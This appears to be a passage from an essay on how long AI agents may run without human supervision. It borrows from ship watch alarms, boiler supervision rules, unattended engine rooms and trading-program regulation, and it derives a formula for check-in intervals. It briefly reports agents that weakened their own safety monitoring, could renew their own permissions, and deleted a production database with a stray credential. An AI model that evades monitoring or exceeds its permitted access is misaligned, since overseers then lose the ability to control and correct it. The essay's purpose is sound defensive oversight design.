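A ship's watch alarm is designed on the assumption that somebody else on board can take over. The main international convention on ship safety requires the alarm. The International Maritime Organization's *Performance Standards for a Bridge Navigational Watch Alarm System (BNWAS)* (2002), resolution MSC.128(75), recommends minimum performance standards for it to governments. IEC's *Maritime navigation and radiocommunication equipment and systems* (2026), a draft technical standard, still incorporates them.

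The alarm stays silent for a waiting period of 3 to 12 minutes, which the ship's master chooses. Any reset by the officer on watch starts a new waiting period. If the officer does not reset it in time, the alarm escalates:

| Time after the waiting period ends | What happens if nobody resets the alarm |
|---|---|
| 0 seconds | A light flashes on the bridge |
| 15 seconds | An alarm sounds on the bridge |
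| 30 seconds | An alarm sounds where the master or a backup officer is |
| 2 minutes | An alarm sounds where other crew members who could take corrective action are |

With the longest waiting period, the final alarm sounds 14 minutes after the officer's last reset. Larger ships may allow up to 90 seconds more to give the master or backup officer time to reach the bridge. Ships that do not carry passengers may sound the last two alarms together. The alarms away from the bridge must be loud enough to wake people.

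Several of the requirements would help against the railway failures. Holding down the reset button does not extend the waiting period, so a flagstick would not work. The design should also minimise the chance that anything other than the officer operates the reset. The officer can reset the alarm only from parts of the bridge with a proper view out, where they could notice danger. Only the master may change the waiting period or switch the system off, and the equipment must be tamper-proof. But a single press resets the alarm, and a dozing officer could probably still do that.

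The resolution does not require the alarm to slow or stop the ship. A ship without power can still drift into danger, which may be one reason to call somebody who can steer instead of stopping the ship.

### Permission that lapses

None of these rules applies to AI agents, but the designs translate fairly well. The closest equivalent of an alerter is permission that lapses unless a person renews it. An operator might give the agent credentials that expire after four hours. The operator would receive a reminder beforehand and could extend them after looking at the agent's work. If nobody did, the systems the agent uses would refuse its requests. Those systems should enforce the expiry themselves, so that it does not depend on the agent's cooperation.

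In the weekend example, permission granted at 18:00 on Friday would lapse at 22:00. An agent that misread its instructions at 19:00 would make about 6 mistaken changes to live systems before it stopped, compared with 124 if it ran until Monday. But the firm would lose the other 59 hours of work unless someone renewed the permission 15 times, including at 02:00 and 06:00 every night.

The operator would then be tempted to write a script that renews the permission automatically. Such a script would be equivalent to the horn sequencer at Hoxie. The record would show 15 renewals even though nobody had looked at the agent.

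A dead-man control can also be defeated by accident. Many computer systems log a user out after a period of inactivity, and an operator might rely on this to stop a forgotten agent. But if the agent uses the operator's account and the system can't distinguish its activity from the operator's, the agent's work will keep resetting the timer. An open laptop or a live connection is also weak evidence that someone is supervising, since either can last all night with nobody there, much as the weight of a leg can hold down a pedal.

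An agent might also renew its own permission deliberately. It could do this if the renewal link arrives by email and it can read the operator's inbox. According to ABC News' *OpenAI says its AI agents disabled their own monitoring* (2026), OpenAI reported in October that agents had weakened its internal safety monitoring while carrying out tasks. Renewal should therefore require something the agent cannot access, such as a physical security key or a phone with no connection to the agent's accounts. The agent should also be unable to change how long its permission lasts, just as only the master can change the waiting period on a ship.

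A real person may still renew without checking on the agent. Somebody woken at 02:00 by a phone notification can tap "approve" and go back to sleep, and Sugar Valley suggests that they might barely remember it. One solution is to put the renewal button on a page that lists what the agent has done since the last check, similar to the ship's requirement for a proper view. The page could also ask a question that the operator can answer only by reading the list, such as which live system the agent changed last. The check should be brief, because a tedious one would give operators a reason to automate it, just as intrusive alerters gave engineers a reason to tamper with them.

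Escalation would help when the operator does not respond. The software could contact a colleague on call, and end the agent's permission if the colleague did not reply either. As on a ship, the colleague must be able to take over, which includes knowing enough about the job to decide whether it should continue.

Permission that lapses unless renewed limits how long an agent can run unchecked, but it does not prevent harm that happens quickly. The PocketOS deletion took far less time than any practical renewal interval, so lapsing permission cannot replace securement.

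### When stopping does harm

Stopping a train is usually safe, although a stopped train can roll away, as one did at Lac-Mégantic. An agent can cause harm by stopping partway through a task. Suppose an agent is moving 100,000 customer records from an old database to a new one, deleting each original as it goes, and its permission lapses after 60,000. Staff will find customers missing from both databases, and any orders they take overnight will make the records harder to recombine.

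The operator needs a safe stopping state, in which everything works properly without the agent. For the database, that means using either the old copy or the new one in full. The agent could copy all the records without deleting any, check the new copy, and only then switch the firm's software over to it. If the agent stopped before the switch, staff could keep using the old database.

Many jobs have no single point like this, but the operator can often divide them into small batches. Database software can treat a batch as a "transaction", which either finishes completely or leaves the data unchanged. A record of completed batches, stored outside the agent, would let a person resume from the first unfinished batch.

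The permission could then lapse in two steps. At the deadline, the agent would lose the ability to start new work but keep the access it needed to finish or reverse the current batch. A few minutes later, it would lose that access too. Ordinary software should be able to reverse an unfinished batch without the model, since the agent may have stopped because it was malfunctioning.

A complete stop also has to cover anything the agent has started or scheduled. An agent may have scheduled emails, started programs on other computers or set a timer that will wake it again. Ending the main program leaves all of these in place. Before leaving, the operator could run a version of the locomotive test by letting the permission expire halfway through a job on a disposable copy of the system. The test passes if all activity stops and the data remains usable.

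Some jobs have a stage that nobody can safely interrupt. A competent person should stay until that stage is over, as they should while a crane is holding a load.

### Switches that start something

In popular use, "dead man's switch" can also refer to a service that sends letters, passwords or documents to chosen people if its owner stops checking in. This is almost the opposite of the railway meaning, because the owner's silence starts an action.

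An operator can easily create such a switch with an agent, perhaps without thinking of it as one. For example, the operator might tell the agent to accept a supplier's offer if the operator has not replied by noon on Sunday, or might use software that asks for approval and goes ahead if nobody objects within ten minutes.

The two kinds of switch have very different consequences when triggered by mistake. Silence may mean that the operator has died, but it is much more likely to mean a flat phone battery. In that case, a switch that stops the agent loses a night's work, while one that lets the agent accept the offer may commit the firm to a contract when nobody is available to correct the mistake.

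None of the railway or shipping devices described here lets a machine do more when its operator goes silent. The ship's alarm does act, but it only calls for help, and the officer can cancel the call with one press. It seems reasonable for the silence of an agent's operator to trigger similar steps, such as freezing a payment card, making an extra backup or alerting a colleague, which are all easy to undo.

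An owner may have a good reason to want more, such as passing passwords to family after a death. A long delay, repeated attempts to reach the owner by different routes, and confirmation from a second person would make a false trigger much less likely.

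## On what terms may a machine run for hours or days with nobody beside it?

An operator who has to renew an agent's permission every four hours cannot go away for the weekend. Owners of boilers and ships wanted to leave machinery alone for longer than that, and regulators gradually came to allow it, provided that automatic devices did what the operator had been there to do.

The Bioenergy Association's *Code of Practice*, which covers boilers in New Zealand, allows more unattended running than it once did. Its drafting committee made the change because high-integrity, self-monitoring controls had become available, and warned that it placed "substantial obligations on the controller". HSE's *Safe management of industrial steam and hot water boilers* (2011), a leaflet from Britain's workplace safety regulator, attributes a significant increase in unmanned boilers mainly to more reliable electronic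 controls. SOE's *Is your boiler house safe*, an article for British plant engineers, adds that owners were also trying to save money on attendants, but it still treats regular visits by a trained operator as essential, however good the controls are.

### Levels of supervision for boilers

In an ordinary industrial steam boiler, hot gas from a furnace passes through tubes surrounded by water, and the water keeps the metal from overheating. If the water falls low enough to expose the heated surfaces while the burner is still firing, the furnace can collapse or the boiler can burst. According to Plant & Works Engineering, a trade magazine, British guidance last revised in 1989 treated overheating from low water as the most common cause of boiler explosions and damage.

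The current British guidance is the Combustion Engineering Association's *Guidance on the Safe Operation of Steam Boilers* (2024), usually called BG01. It is not law, but a firm that follows it will normally meet its health and safety duties. BG01 has five levels of supervision, which differ mainly in how far away the "competent boiler operator" may be. A competent boiler operator is someone who has passed an assessed course and knows the boilers on that site.

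| Level | Where the boiler operator must be | Who else must be able to answer alarms |
|---|---|---|
| Local control and alarms | Close to the boiler whenever it runs | Nobody |
| Fail safe and alarm | On site, able to reach the boiler house within 5 minutes | Nobody |
| Automatic shutdown on limiters | Anywhere, but must visit at least daily | A trained person on site |
| Remote monitoring, fail safe | Anywhere, but must visit at least every 24 hours | A trained person at the monitoring location |
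| Continuous remote monitoring on limiters | Anywhere, but must visit at least every 72 hours | A trained person at the monitoring location |

The five-minute limit makes sense because a boiler can become dangerous quickly. "Sinking time" is the engineers' term for how long the water takes to fall from the shutdown probe to the highest heated surface. The Combustion Engineering Association's *Can you get to the boiler in time* (2021) puts it at about five or seven minutes, depending on the fuel. Somebody at home probably won't reach the boiler in that time, though somebody on site may.

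The last three levels therefore rely on the boiler to shut itself down, and the person who answers the alarm mainly confirms that it has. In BG01's example, that person only has to press a red button if a red light comes on, then contact the boiler operator on duty.

BG01 requires a risk assessment of the particular boiler house, so a firm cannot choose a level just by buying the right equipment. It describes three typical sets of equipment but ties none of them to a level. The same boiler may need somebody beside it during start-up and daily visits during production, yet be safe to leave for a weekend when production has stopped and someone local is still monitoring the alarms. A highly automated boiler may need full attendance if the factory cannot do without steam. BG01 calls the 72-hour level "extremely rare", because the monitoring equipment is expensive and risk assessments tend to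 uncover unforeseen problems.

The same two intervals appear in EN 12953-6:2024, the European standard for boiler safety equipment, reproduced in iTeh Standards' *Shell Boilers*. An advisory annex recommends how to operate and test boilers that run for up to 24 or 72 hours without human intervention. The 72-hour limit is not absolute, but for longer periods the standard's rules on water quality require a separate hazard analysis.

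EU guidance is more cautious about unattended runs longer than a day. CLAP's *Guideline H-15* (2016), which interprets EU pressure equipment law, permits a boiler to run for 24 hours without continuous supervision if the attendant tests the limiters at adequate intervals. Member states may set further requirements for longer periods, such as automatic monitoring of water quality. The European Commission describes such guidelines as a non-binding reference for applying the law consistently.

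### What must be in place before the operator leaves

A boiler needs limiters as well as ordinary controls. A control keeps the water near its normal level, for instance by running a pump. A limiter acts only when the level passes a set bound, cutting off the fuel and locking it out.

Older boilers often have two low-water devices, a cut-out and a limiter. When the water first falls too low, the cut-out stops the burner but lets it restart automatically once the level recovers. If the water keeps falling, the limiter shuts the burner down completely. Somebody must then find the cause, restore the water level and restart the burner by hand. BG01 warns that this combination may not be good enough for a boiler with nobody on site.

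Newer boilers have two low-water limiters, which must be mechanically and electrically independent so that one fault cannot disable both. The iTeh Standards text also requires limiters to work independently of the ordinary controls, unless those controls cannot affect their safety function. Even an independent limiter can fail unnoticed, so BG01 calls for testing the level limiters at least weekly unless a risk assessment justifies something else.

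Testing creates a hazard because a technician may need to bypass a limiter and could forget to reconnect it. The European standard allows a bypass of both channels of a two-channel water level limiter for 30 seconds, and most other bypasses for five minutes. After that, the fuel must shut off and lock out. CLAP's guideline has a similar safeguard for boilers that need to run with some safety devices disabled. Disabling those devices must also disable the mode for running without continuous supervision.

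The rules on water quality are the clearest example of equipment replacing attendance as a boiler runs unattended for longer. Impurities in the water can leave scale on the metal, which causes overheating, and the Combustion Engineering Association repeats a trade saying that 95% of steam boiler failures trace back to water quality. Under the European standard, if the unattended period is no more than 24 hours, somebody can test the boiler water by hand each day. For periods between 24 and 72 hours, a device must measure the water's conductivity continuously, and the boiler must shut down and lock out if the reading stays outside the limits for too long.

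A boiler that sends its alarms elsewhere also needs a reliable link. An automatic dialler, which phones someone when an alarm goes off, does not provide one by itself, because if the phone line fails, that person hears nothing, just as they would if the boiler were running normally. BG01 accepts a dialler as a robust means of monitoring only if it can check that the line works, act when the line fails, or let somebody check the boiler's condition and shut it down remotely.

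If the boiler is visited daily, the monitoring system must sound an alarm when the link fails. If it is visited every 72 hours, the boiler must also shut down, presumably because the link is part of what justifies the operator's long absence.

The remote stop needs its own wiring as well. The Combustion Engineering Association recommends that it use completely different relays and components from the alarms and burner controls. Somebody will press the stop only when the automatic shutdown may have failed, and if the two systems shared parts, the same fault could disable both.

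### Why a person must start and restart the boiler

At every level of supervision, BG01 requires the competent operator to be present when a boiler warms up from cold, joins the other boilers supplying steam, or restarts after a lock-out. Conditions change quickly at these times. For example, water expands as it heats, so the operator must correct the level. The operator must also test the controls and limiters before putting the boiler into service. The iTeh Standards text requires the operator to stay until the boiler is running normally, even after a remote start.

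When a boiler alarm sounds unexpectedly, the operator does not yet know the cause. The water may be low because a pump failed, a strainer blocked or a valve stuck open, or the reading may be false. The Combustion Engineering Association tells operators to find and fix the cause before refilling the boiler, never to put cold water into a hot boiler, and to test the full range of alarms before leaving a repaired boiler unattended. A boiler that restarted automatically could repeat the fault with less water each time.

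The European standard defines a lock-out as a shutdown that only a manual reset on site can end. BG01 does not allow people whose only function is to monitor alarms to perform that reset. They can make the boiler safe by stopping it, which takes little training, but deciding whether it is safe to run again takes much more. BG01 also forbids repeated attempts to restart a boiler unless they are part of a controlled search for the fault.

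### Unattended engine rooms

The shipping industry made the same exchange at about the time ships acquired automatic engine controls. IMO's *Recommendation on Safety Measures for Periodically Unattended Machinery Spaces of Cargo Ships* (1971) treats an engine room as unattended when the watchkeeper has been moved somewhere they cannot directly see, smell, touch or hear the first signs of danger, and automatic alarms and controls compensate for their absence. Having someone in a control room next door makes the engine room attended only if they have an effective view of it and the crew also inspects the machinery at reasonable intervals. By that definition, a person watching an agent's dashboard would probably be supervising an unattended machine.

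The recommendation's general test is that removing the watchkeeper should not reduce the ship's safety, as far as reasonable and practicable. It assumes that qualified people are available to answer alarms. The equipment must prove reliable during the ship's initial operation before the national authority agrees to unattended running. The ship must also carry enough people to staff the engine room again if an essential alarm or control fails.

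SOLAS, the convention that also requires ships' watch alarms, made much of this binding. The European Union's *Directive 2009/45/EC of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2009) applies closely similar rules to passenger ships on domestic voyages. The ship must be as safe as one with a staffed engine room "in all sailing conditions, including manoeuvring", and must carry documents showing that it is fit to run with its engine room unattended. Even the drainage wells at the bottom of the engine room must be large enough to hold the liquid that normally collects during the unattended period.

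The alarm system must connect to at least one engineer's cabin, and a further alarm must summon the engineers if nobody attends to the first one within a limited time. Similarly, under the US rule 46 CFR 62.50-30, reproduced by FindLaw, an "assistance-needed" alarm must sound if nobody acknowledges an alarm at the control centre in the time an engineer would need to get there from the machinery spaces or the engineers' quarters. It must also sound if the alarm system loses its normal power supply. Before leaving the engine room, the crew must complete and log a checklist confirming that they have done the daily maintenance, minimised fire and flooding hazards, and left the plant in a suitable state.

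Ships differ most from boilers in how they respond to a lost connection, because a ship without power may not be safe, as a stopped boiler usually is. If the remote control of the engine fails, the EU directive requires an alarm, and the propeller must normally keep its speed and direction until somebody takes over locally. A safety system must shut down any part of the plant whose malfunction presents an immediate danger, but it may stop the ship's propulsion only where continuing could lead to serious damage, complete breakdown or an explosion.

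Under Canada's *Marine Personnel Regulations*, a properly equipped vessel may run with its engine room periodically unattended if its remote control and monitoring systems are inspected at least every 12 months. But vessels of 500 gross tonnage or more may not do this while manoeuvring or in a narrow channel or fairway. The crew has much less time to deal with a failure there than in open water, even if the machinery is just as reliable.

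Some evidence suggests that the exchange relieves crews less than it should. Riviera's *Lloyds Register alarm overload undermines ship safety* reports a study of 11 vessels in which alarms disrupted 63% of rest periods on ships with unattended engine rooms. Lloyd's Register's *How the maritime industry can address alarm fatigue* describes a cruise ship departure during which the watchkeeper silenced 34 of 42 observed alarms as repeating, irrelevant or illogical. Lloyd's Register, which inspects and classifies ships, also ran a pilot that cut one cruise ship's alerts by almost half in six months, mostly by correcting valve installations, replacing faulty sensors and tuning existing systems. Riviera's *Engineroom alarms need dedicated standards* reports that marine engineers asked the IMO in January 2026 for separate standards for engine-room alarms, partly to keep engineers from being overwhelmed.

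Owners of ships with unattended machinery had counted on somebody being free to answer alarms. If alarms wake that person most nights, the ship still depends on their attention, but they are tired and farther from the machinery.

### Applying the terms to an agent

The 63-hour weekend run would fit only the last of BG01's five levels, which few boilers reach. If the exchange is a fair guide, the firm should have a substitute for each thing a person in the office would have done.

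#### An attended first phase

The firm in the weekend example starts its agent at 18:00 and leaves immediately, which the boiler rules would not allow. Suppose it had started the agent at 16:00 and somebody had watched until 18:00. If the agent still misread its instructions an hour into the run, that person would have had an hour to notice the error, and the agent would have made about 2 mistaken changes to live systems in that time.

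An uneventful first two hours would be less reassuring for an agent than for a boiler, because a boiler in normal operation mostly keeps doing the same thing. An agent may finish repairing tests at midnight and begin something nobody has watched it do. The operator could limit the unattended part of the run to kinds of work that someone has already watched the agent do. A new model version, tool or credential should probably require another attended start, since any of them could change how the agent behaves.

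The 1971 engine room recommendation suggests a longer trial as well. An operator could run the agent during working hours for several days, with all limits and alarms switched on, before leaving it alone overnight. Some work may still be unsuitable to leave running overnight. Moving a live customer database is a little like taking a ship through a narrow channel, because the operator would have very little time to correct a mistake, even with a reliable agent.

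#### Limits outside the model

An agent's written instructions are more like a control than a limiter. They usually keep the agent within bounds, but they depend on the model whose mistake the operator is worried about, as they did at PocketOS.

Like a train's hand brakes, a limiter has to hold no matter what the model produces. A bank can refuse payments above a total, and a hosting service can refuse deletions. A gateway, a separate program that carries all the agent's network traffic, can block requests to unapproved addresses. Two limits that run inside the agent's own software may fail together, so the most serious hazards should have limits in different systems.

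The rule on bypasses would be easy to copy. An engineer who raises a spending cap late on a Friday to finish a test may forget to lower it. The cap could reset automatically after five minutes, and the software could block any unattended run from starting while a limit is switched off.

Automatic limits matter even more for agents than for boilers because agents can do damage faster. A boiler's sinking time gives a nearby operator several minutes to respond, far longer than the PocketOS deletion took.

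#### A stop that only a person can lift

Many long-running agents recover from failures and resume by themselves. This is useful after a brief network fault, when nothing is wrong with the work, much as a cut-out lets a burner restart once the water level recovers. But if the agent has tried to exceed its spending limit or delete protected data, resuming automatically could let it try again, perhaps by another route.

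The operator needs to separate a slow server, which might pause the agent for ten minutes, from a breach of a serious limit, which would lock it out until a competent person had found the cause. As with lapsed permission, the lock has to cover scheduled jobs, and the agent must not be able to release it.

Boiler rules require an on-site reset, which has no exact equivalent when the work is on a server. The requirement seems meant to ensure that someone examines the machine before restarting it. The page suggested for renewing permission could serve here too, if it also showed the breach and the current state of the affected systems. A night-shift colleague could have the power to stop the agent but not to restart it. A larger question is what that colleague needs to know and be able to do, especially if they supervise many agents.

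If an agent keeps hitting the same limit, raising the limit may be the wrong response. The Combustion Engineering Association attributes regular low water in boilers to overloading, and recommends reducing the surges in demand. Similarly, an agent that uses its whole budget every night may have a badly defined task.

#### A safe state on loss of contact

An agent that emails its operator when something goes wrong has the same weakness as an automatic dialler. If the agent crashes, loses its connection or does not detect the problem, the operator receives no email and may assume all is well.

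A better arrangement would have a separate monitoring service send a signal to the gateway every minute or so. If several in a row failed to arrive, the gateway would stop new work and the service would alert a person. The firm could test this by disconnecting the monitor. Permission that lapses depends on a person's attention, but here a machine checks the link, so the person can sleep unless it fails.

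The right response to a lost link depends on what the agent does. A coding agent can usually finish its current batch and stop, like a boiler. An agent that adjusts the capacity of a busy website may be more like a ship, because switching off the extra servers could make the site fail. It might be safer for that agent to keep the last approved settings and change nothing else until someone takes over.

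### Does an agent have a water level?

The main objection to this is that limiters need something to measure. Engineers can base a boiler's low-water limit on the level at which they calculate that physical danger begins. But no single reading shows that an agent has misunderstood its task, and a limit such as $100 a day is a judgement about acceptable losses.

An operator can still measure several quantities around an agent, including its spending, deletions, credential use and outgoing traffic. The protection these measures provide depends heavily on how the operator defines them.

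- **Spending.** A cap works well for payments, as long as it applies to the total. With only a limit on each purchase, an agent that could not make one payment of $500 might make five of $100. It does not cover commitments such as the $31,000 sponsorship.
- **Deletions.** Counting deletions would not have helped PocketOS, since a single command removed the entire database. A limit based on what the command would destroy, such as a ban on deleting any storage volume without a person's approval, would have stopped it.
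- **Credentials.** If all the PocketOS agent's traffic had passed through a gateway that accepted only the credentials issued for the job, the gateway could have rejected the stray token and locked the agent out before the deletion.
- **Outbound traffic.** A limit on volume could catch an agent copying a large customer database to an outside address, but a password is only a few characters long. A list of permitted destinations would help with both, unless the agent sent the password to a destination on the list.

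These limits are best at catching actions that are large, forbidden or out of place, and much worse at catching mistaken work that looks ordinary. In the weekend example, the agent makes two live changes an hour both before and after it misreads its instructions, so a limit on the hourly rate would not catch the mistake.

A limit on the total number of changes would do better. If the gateway locked the agent out of live systems after 20 changes, the agent would reach the limit at 04:00 on Saturday. It would have made two changes before the mistake and 18 after it, compared with 124 mistaken changes by Monday morning without this limit. The limit would contain the damage without detecting the error, but it would also block live changes for the other 53 hours, even when the agent was working correctly. The firm would need to calculate separately how long to let the agent run before a person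 looks at the work.

The objection is therefore partly right, but it makes boilers sound simpler than they are. A boiler can have plenty of water while the water's chemistry slowly ruins the metal. The European standard requires someone to test the water every day, and allows a longer absence only if a device measures it continuously.

The same approach would work for an agent. If the operator has a reliable automatic limit on a type of harm, the agent can run unattended for longer while able to cause that harm. If there is no such limit, a person should check the action first, or the agent should not be able to take it unattended. For example, nobody has a reliable automatic check for unwise promises in emails, so an agent running overnight could draft emails but not send them. The user would then have found the sponsorship offer as an unsent draft in the morning.

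## How long may the gap between checks be?

Automatic limits let some mistakes through, and these continue until a person looks at the work. The operator therefore has to choose a check-in interval, the longest time allowed between human checks. Many machinery rules give a number, such as the 72 hours in British boiler guidance, without explaining the choice. The US rule on locomotive alerters gives a formula, which makes the reasoning behind it easier to reconstruct.

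### The alerter formula

The rule, reproduced by FindLaw, sets the alerter's countdown in seconds at 2400 divided by the speed in miles per hour. The countdown lasts 40 seconds at 60 mph and 80 seconds at 30 mph.

The number 2400 looks arbitrary until one works out how far the train travels during the countdown. A train moving at v miles per hour covers v/3600 miles each second. Over 2400/v seconds it covers:

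v/3600 × 2400/v = 2400/3600 = 2/3 of a mile

At 20 mph or above, the train covers two-thirds of a mile (about 1.07 kilometres) between checks, because the speed cancels out. Below 20 mph, the rule fixes the countdown at about two minutes, so the distance depends on speed.

| Speed | Countdown | Range the rule allows | Distance covered in the countdown |
|---|---|---|---|
| 60 mph | 40 seconds | 30 to 50 seconds | 2/3 mile |
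| 30 mph | 80 seconds | 70 to 90 seconds | 2/3 mile |
| 20 mph | 120 seconds | 110 to 130 seconds | 2/3 mile |
| 10 mph | 120 seconds | 110 to 130 seconds | 1/3 mile |

The 10-second tolerance matters more at high speed. At 60 mph, a train with a compliant alerter can travel from half a mile to five-sixths of a mile before the alarm sounds.

The original rule applied the formula at every speed, which would have given a train at 5 mph an eight-minute countdown. The Association of American Railroads, an industry body, asked for a maximum of about 120 seconds. The Federal Railroad Administration agreed in December 2012, but only for speeds below 20 mph. At higher speeds, it refused to allow more frequent alarms than the formula gives.

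In its decision, the agency cited a rear-end collision that killed two people at Red Oak, Iowa, in April 2011. The train was travelling at about 23 mph, and its alerter was about seven seconds from activating. Neither the formula nor the 120-second maximum would have prevented the deaths, but the agency used the accident as an example of how a few seconds can matter even at low speed.

The formula keeps distance constant, but distance is only a rough proxy for harm. A train at 60 mph has four times the kinetic energy it has at 30 mph and takes longer to stop. Still, the basic idea, that somebody should check on a machine sooner if it can go wrong faster, is easy to apply elsewhere.

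### Rules for trading programs

Trading programs are the closest precedent in software. Like many agents, they act on outside systems using their operator's access, and their mistakes can lose a lot of money before anyone notices.

*Commission Delegated Regulation (EU) 2017/589* requires investment firms to monitor all their algorithmic trading in real time whenever they are sending orders. Both the trader in charge of the program and a risk control function that does not answer to the trader and can challenge them must do this monitoring. The monitoring system must produce alerts within five seconds of an event.

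The UK's copy of the regulation also requires firms to have a "kill functionality" that lets them immediately cancel any or all of their unexecuted orders on every trading venue they use. Firms must be able to identify the program and the trader, desk or client responsible for each order, so they can cancel one program's orders and leave the rest. The function does not reverse completed trades, which is one reason to raise alerts quickly.

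Under these rules, an investment firm may not leave a trading program unattended while it is sending orders. ESMA's *Supervisory Briefing on Algorithmic Trading in the EU* (2026), non-binding guidance from the EU's financial markets regulator, explains that trading is algorithmic if a program determines details of an order such as its timing, price or quantity, even if a trader has to approve each order. An AI agent that chose prices for an investment firm would seem to meet this definition, so the rule may already apply to some agents. ESMA notes that the trading rules do not specifically address AI, but asks firms to consider the risks of AI-generated trading signals when they set limits on orders.

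The US Securities and Exchange Commission adopted its market access rule, Rule 15c3-5, in 2010. The rule focuses on checks before an order reaches the market. Brokers with direct access to an exchange must have controls reasonably designed to block orders that exceed preset credit or capital limits or that appear to be mistakes. With limited exceptions, the broker must control these safeguards itself. It must review them at least once a year, and its chief executive must certify each year that they comply with the rule.

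The SEC's *Risk Management Controls for Brokers or Dealers With Market Access* (2010), which announced the rule, gives an example of the danger. A program can place more than 1,000 orders a second. If it malfunctioned and repeatedly placed orders averaging 300 shares at $20 a share, a two-minute delay in detecting the problem could let through 120,000 orders worth $720 million. A person can't review orders that fast, so the control has to act before each order goes out.

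### Knight Capital

A malfunction of this kind nearly ruined no one's safety but cost one firm a fortune.

Knight Capital was a US broker that handled about a tenth of trading in listed US shares. The SEC's *In the Matter of Knight Capital Americas LLC* (2013) describes what went wrong on 1 August 2012. Knight settled the case without admitting or denying the findings.

Knight was adding code to its order router, a program that splits customers' orders into smaller ones and sends them to exchanges. The new code was to replace Power Peg, a function Knight had stopped using in 2003, and it reused the setting that had switched Power Peg on. A technician failed to copy the new code to one of eight servers, and nobody checked the installation.

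Power Peg originally stopped once a customer's order was complete. But in 2005 Knight moved the code that counted completed shares, and it never retested Power Peg. When customers' orders reached the eighth server, Power Peg started and kept sending orders to the market regardless of how many shares it had already traded.

From about 8:01 that morning, one of Knight's systems sent staff 97 automated emails that mentioned the router and the error "Power Peg disabled". The market opened at 9:30, so staff had almost an hour and a half to find the fault before it did any damage. But Knight had not designed these emails as alerts, and staff generally did not review them.

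Over about 45 minutes, the router turned 212 small customer orders into more than 4 million trades in 154 stocks. Knight then had unintended positions of about $3.5 billion in shares it had bought and $3.15 billion in shares it had sold short. It eventually lost more than $460 million on them, or about $10.2 million for each minute the router ran.

More frequent checks after the market opened would not have helped much, because senior staff saw a large position building up at the open. They could not quickly tell where it came from, because the account held trades from several sources. The monitoring tool raised no automatic alerts, did not display the account's limit and fell behind when trading was heavy. Staff tried to fix the router while it was still connected to the market. In one attempt, they removed the new code from the seven servers that had been working correctly, which caused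 the same fault there. Knight had no procedure for deciding when to disconnect a malfunctioning system.

The account had a $2 million limit, but Knight had not linked that limit to anything that would stop orders. If the positions grew at a steady rate, they passed it in less than a second. Knight agreed to pay $12 million in what the SEC (2013) described as its first enforcement action under the market access rule.

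### A general rule for the interval

The alerter formula and the SEC's calculation both multiply a rate by a delay. An operator can use the same arithmetic to set a check-in interval for an agent.

In the worst case, the agent goes wrong immediately after a check. It does harm until the next check, and then for a little longer while somebody notices the problem and stops it. Let H be the most unreviewed harm the operator can tolerate, r the rate at which harm can accrue, and t the time needed to notice and stop. The interval, I, must then satisfy:

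r × (I + t) ≤ H, which means I ≤ H/r − t

No court or regulator has adopted this as a general test for agents. But it spells out an assumption that seems to underlie several of the rules, and an operator who had done the calculation could at least explain their choice of interval.

For the alerter, H is two-thirds of a mile and r is the train's speed. The railway formula leaves out t, although the train keeps moving while the alarm sounds and the brakes take effect.

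For Knight, the main problem was t, the 45 minutes that staff took to stop the router. If the firm had been willing to lose $10 million, H/r would have been about one minute, and subtracting t gives an interval of minus 44 minutes. A negative interval means that no schedule of checks is frequent enough. The operator would have to slow the machine down, limit the damage it can do, respond much faster or install an automatic stop.

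### Setting the interval for the weekend agent

The agent in the weekend example makes 2 changes an hour to live systems. Its operator might decide that 10 unreviewed changes are tolerable, perhaps because one person could check and reverse that many in a morning. The limit has to include correct changes as well as mistaken ones, since nobody knows which are which until someone reviews them.

At 2 changes an hour, the agent reaches 10 in 5 hours. At 20 an hour, which is the combined rate of ten such agents working on the same systems, it takes only 30 minutes. If a person needs 20 minutes to read the log, recognise a problem and stop the work, the intervals are:

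| Live changes per hour | Time to make 10 changes | Longest interval between checks |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 5 hours | 4 hours 40 minutes |
| 20 | 30 minutes | 10 minutes |
| 30 | 20 minutes | None is short enough |

With an interval of 4 hours and 40 minutes, the first check would be at 22:40 on Friday. If the agent misread its instructions at 19:00 and the reviewer stopped it at 23:00, it would have made about 8 mistaken changes instead of 124. The firm would need 13 checks over the weekend.

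The operator should measure the response time, preferably at night. Somebody who takes 20 minutes to respond in the afternoon might take 80 minutes at 03:00, which would shorten the allowed gap between checks to 3 hours and 40 minutes. The EU trading regulation similarly requires firms to periodically test their procedures for contacting monitoring staff, including outside trading hours.

Response time matters much less if the agent's permission lapses at each check, because the agent does no further harm while the reviewer reads. The firm could then let the permission last almost the full 5 hours.

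An agent that can cause several kinds of harm needs a separate calculation for each, and the shortest interval applies. If the weekend agent could also send 4 emails an hour to customers, and the firm could tolerate only 4 that nobody had read, somebody would have to check every 40 minutes. If the agent could draft emails but not send them, the interval would return to 4 hours and 40 minutes.

All of this assumes that a check finds every error. If the reviewer missed an error at the first check and caught it at the next, the agent could make about 19 changes before it stopped, nearly twice as many as the firm had decided to accept.

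### Where the calculation fails

The calculation works best when harm comes from many small, similar events. A single irreversible action can exceed the whole tolerance, as the PocketOS deletion did in nine seconds. If Anthropic's 0.8% figure held for the weekend agent, it would take about one irreversible action an hour, or four to five between checks. Many of these might be harmless, but a later check would come too late to prevent the serious ones.

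For such actions, the operator needs a control that applies before the agent acts. ESMA distinguishes between a "hard block", which a trader cannot override, and a "soft block", which warns the trader but lets them continue. It expects firms to have hard blocks and strongly recommends soft ones. Requiring a person's approval for each deletion of stored data would be a hard block for an agent. If deletions could also be undone for longer than the interval between checks, the operator could reverse any mistaken deletion that got through at the next check.

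Bursts are another problem. An agent that averages 2 live changes an hour may make none all evening and then 30 in a few minutes. The weekend agent takes 120 actions an hour, so it could make 10 live changes in five minutes if every action changed a live system.

An operator could allow for this by using a higher rate in the calculation. The EU regulation requires annual stress tests at twice the highest message and trading volumes of the previous six months, and a similar margin might be sensible for agents. But an interval short enough for the worst possible burst would often be impractical. It would usually be better for the gateway to enforce a maximum rate, such as 2 live changes an hour, and queue the rest. The operator would then know the highest possible rate without predicting what the agent will do.

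Without such a limit, the operator depends on logs to know how fast the agent is acting, and logs can be misleading. If an agent runs a script that edits 500 customer records, its log may show one command. A program that it starts on another computer may not appear at all. In a similar failure at Knight, one part of the system had registered that the customers' orders were complete, but the router never received that information. Knight also had no adequate control to compare the orders leaving the router with those entering it.

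The EU regulation requires firms to compare their own trading logs with records from exchanges, brokers and others, and to do so in real time if those organisations supply the information that quickly. An agent's operator could similarly compare its log with the database's record of changes, the bank's list of payments and the email provider's record of sent messages. If the outside records showed more activity than the log, the operator should stop the agent and find out why, because the interval between checks would be based on too low a rate of activity.

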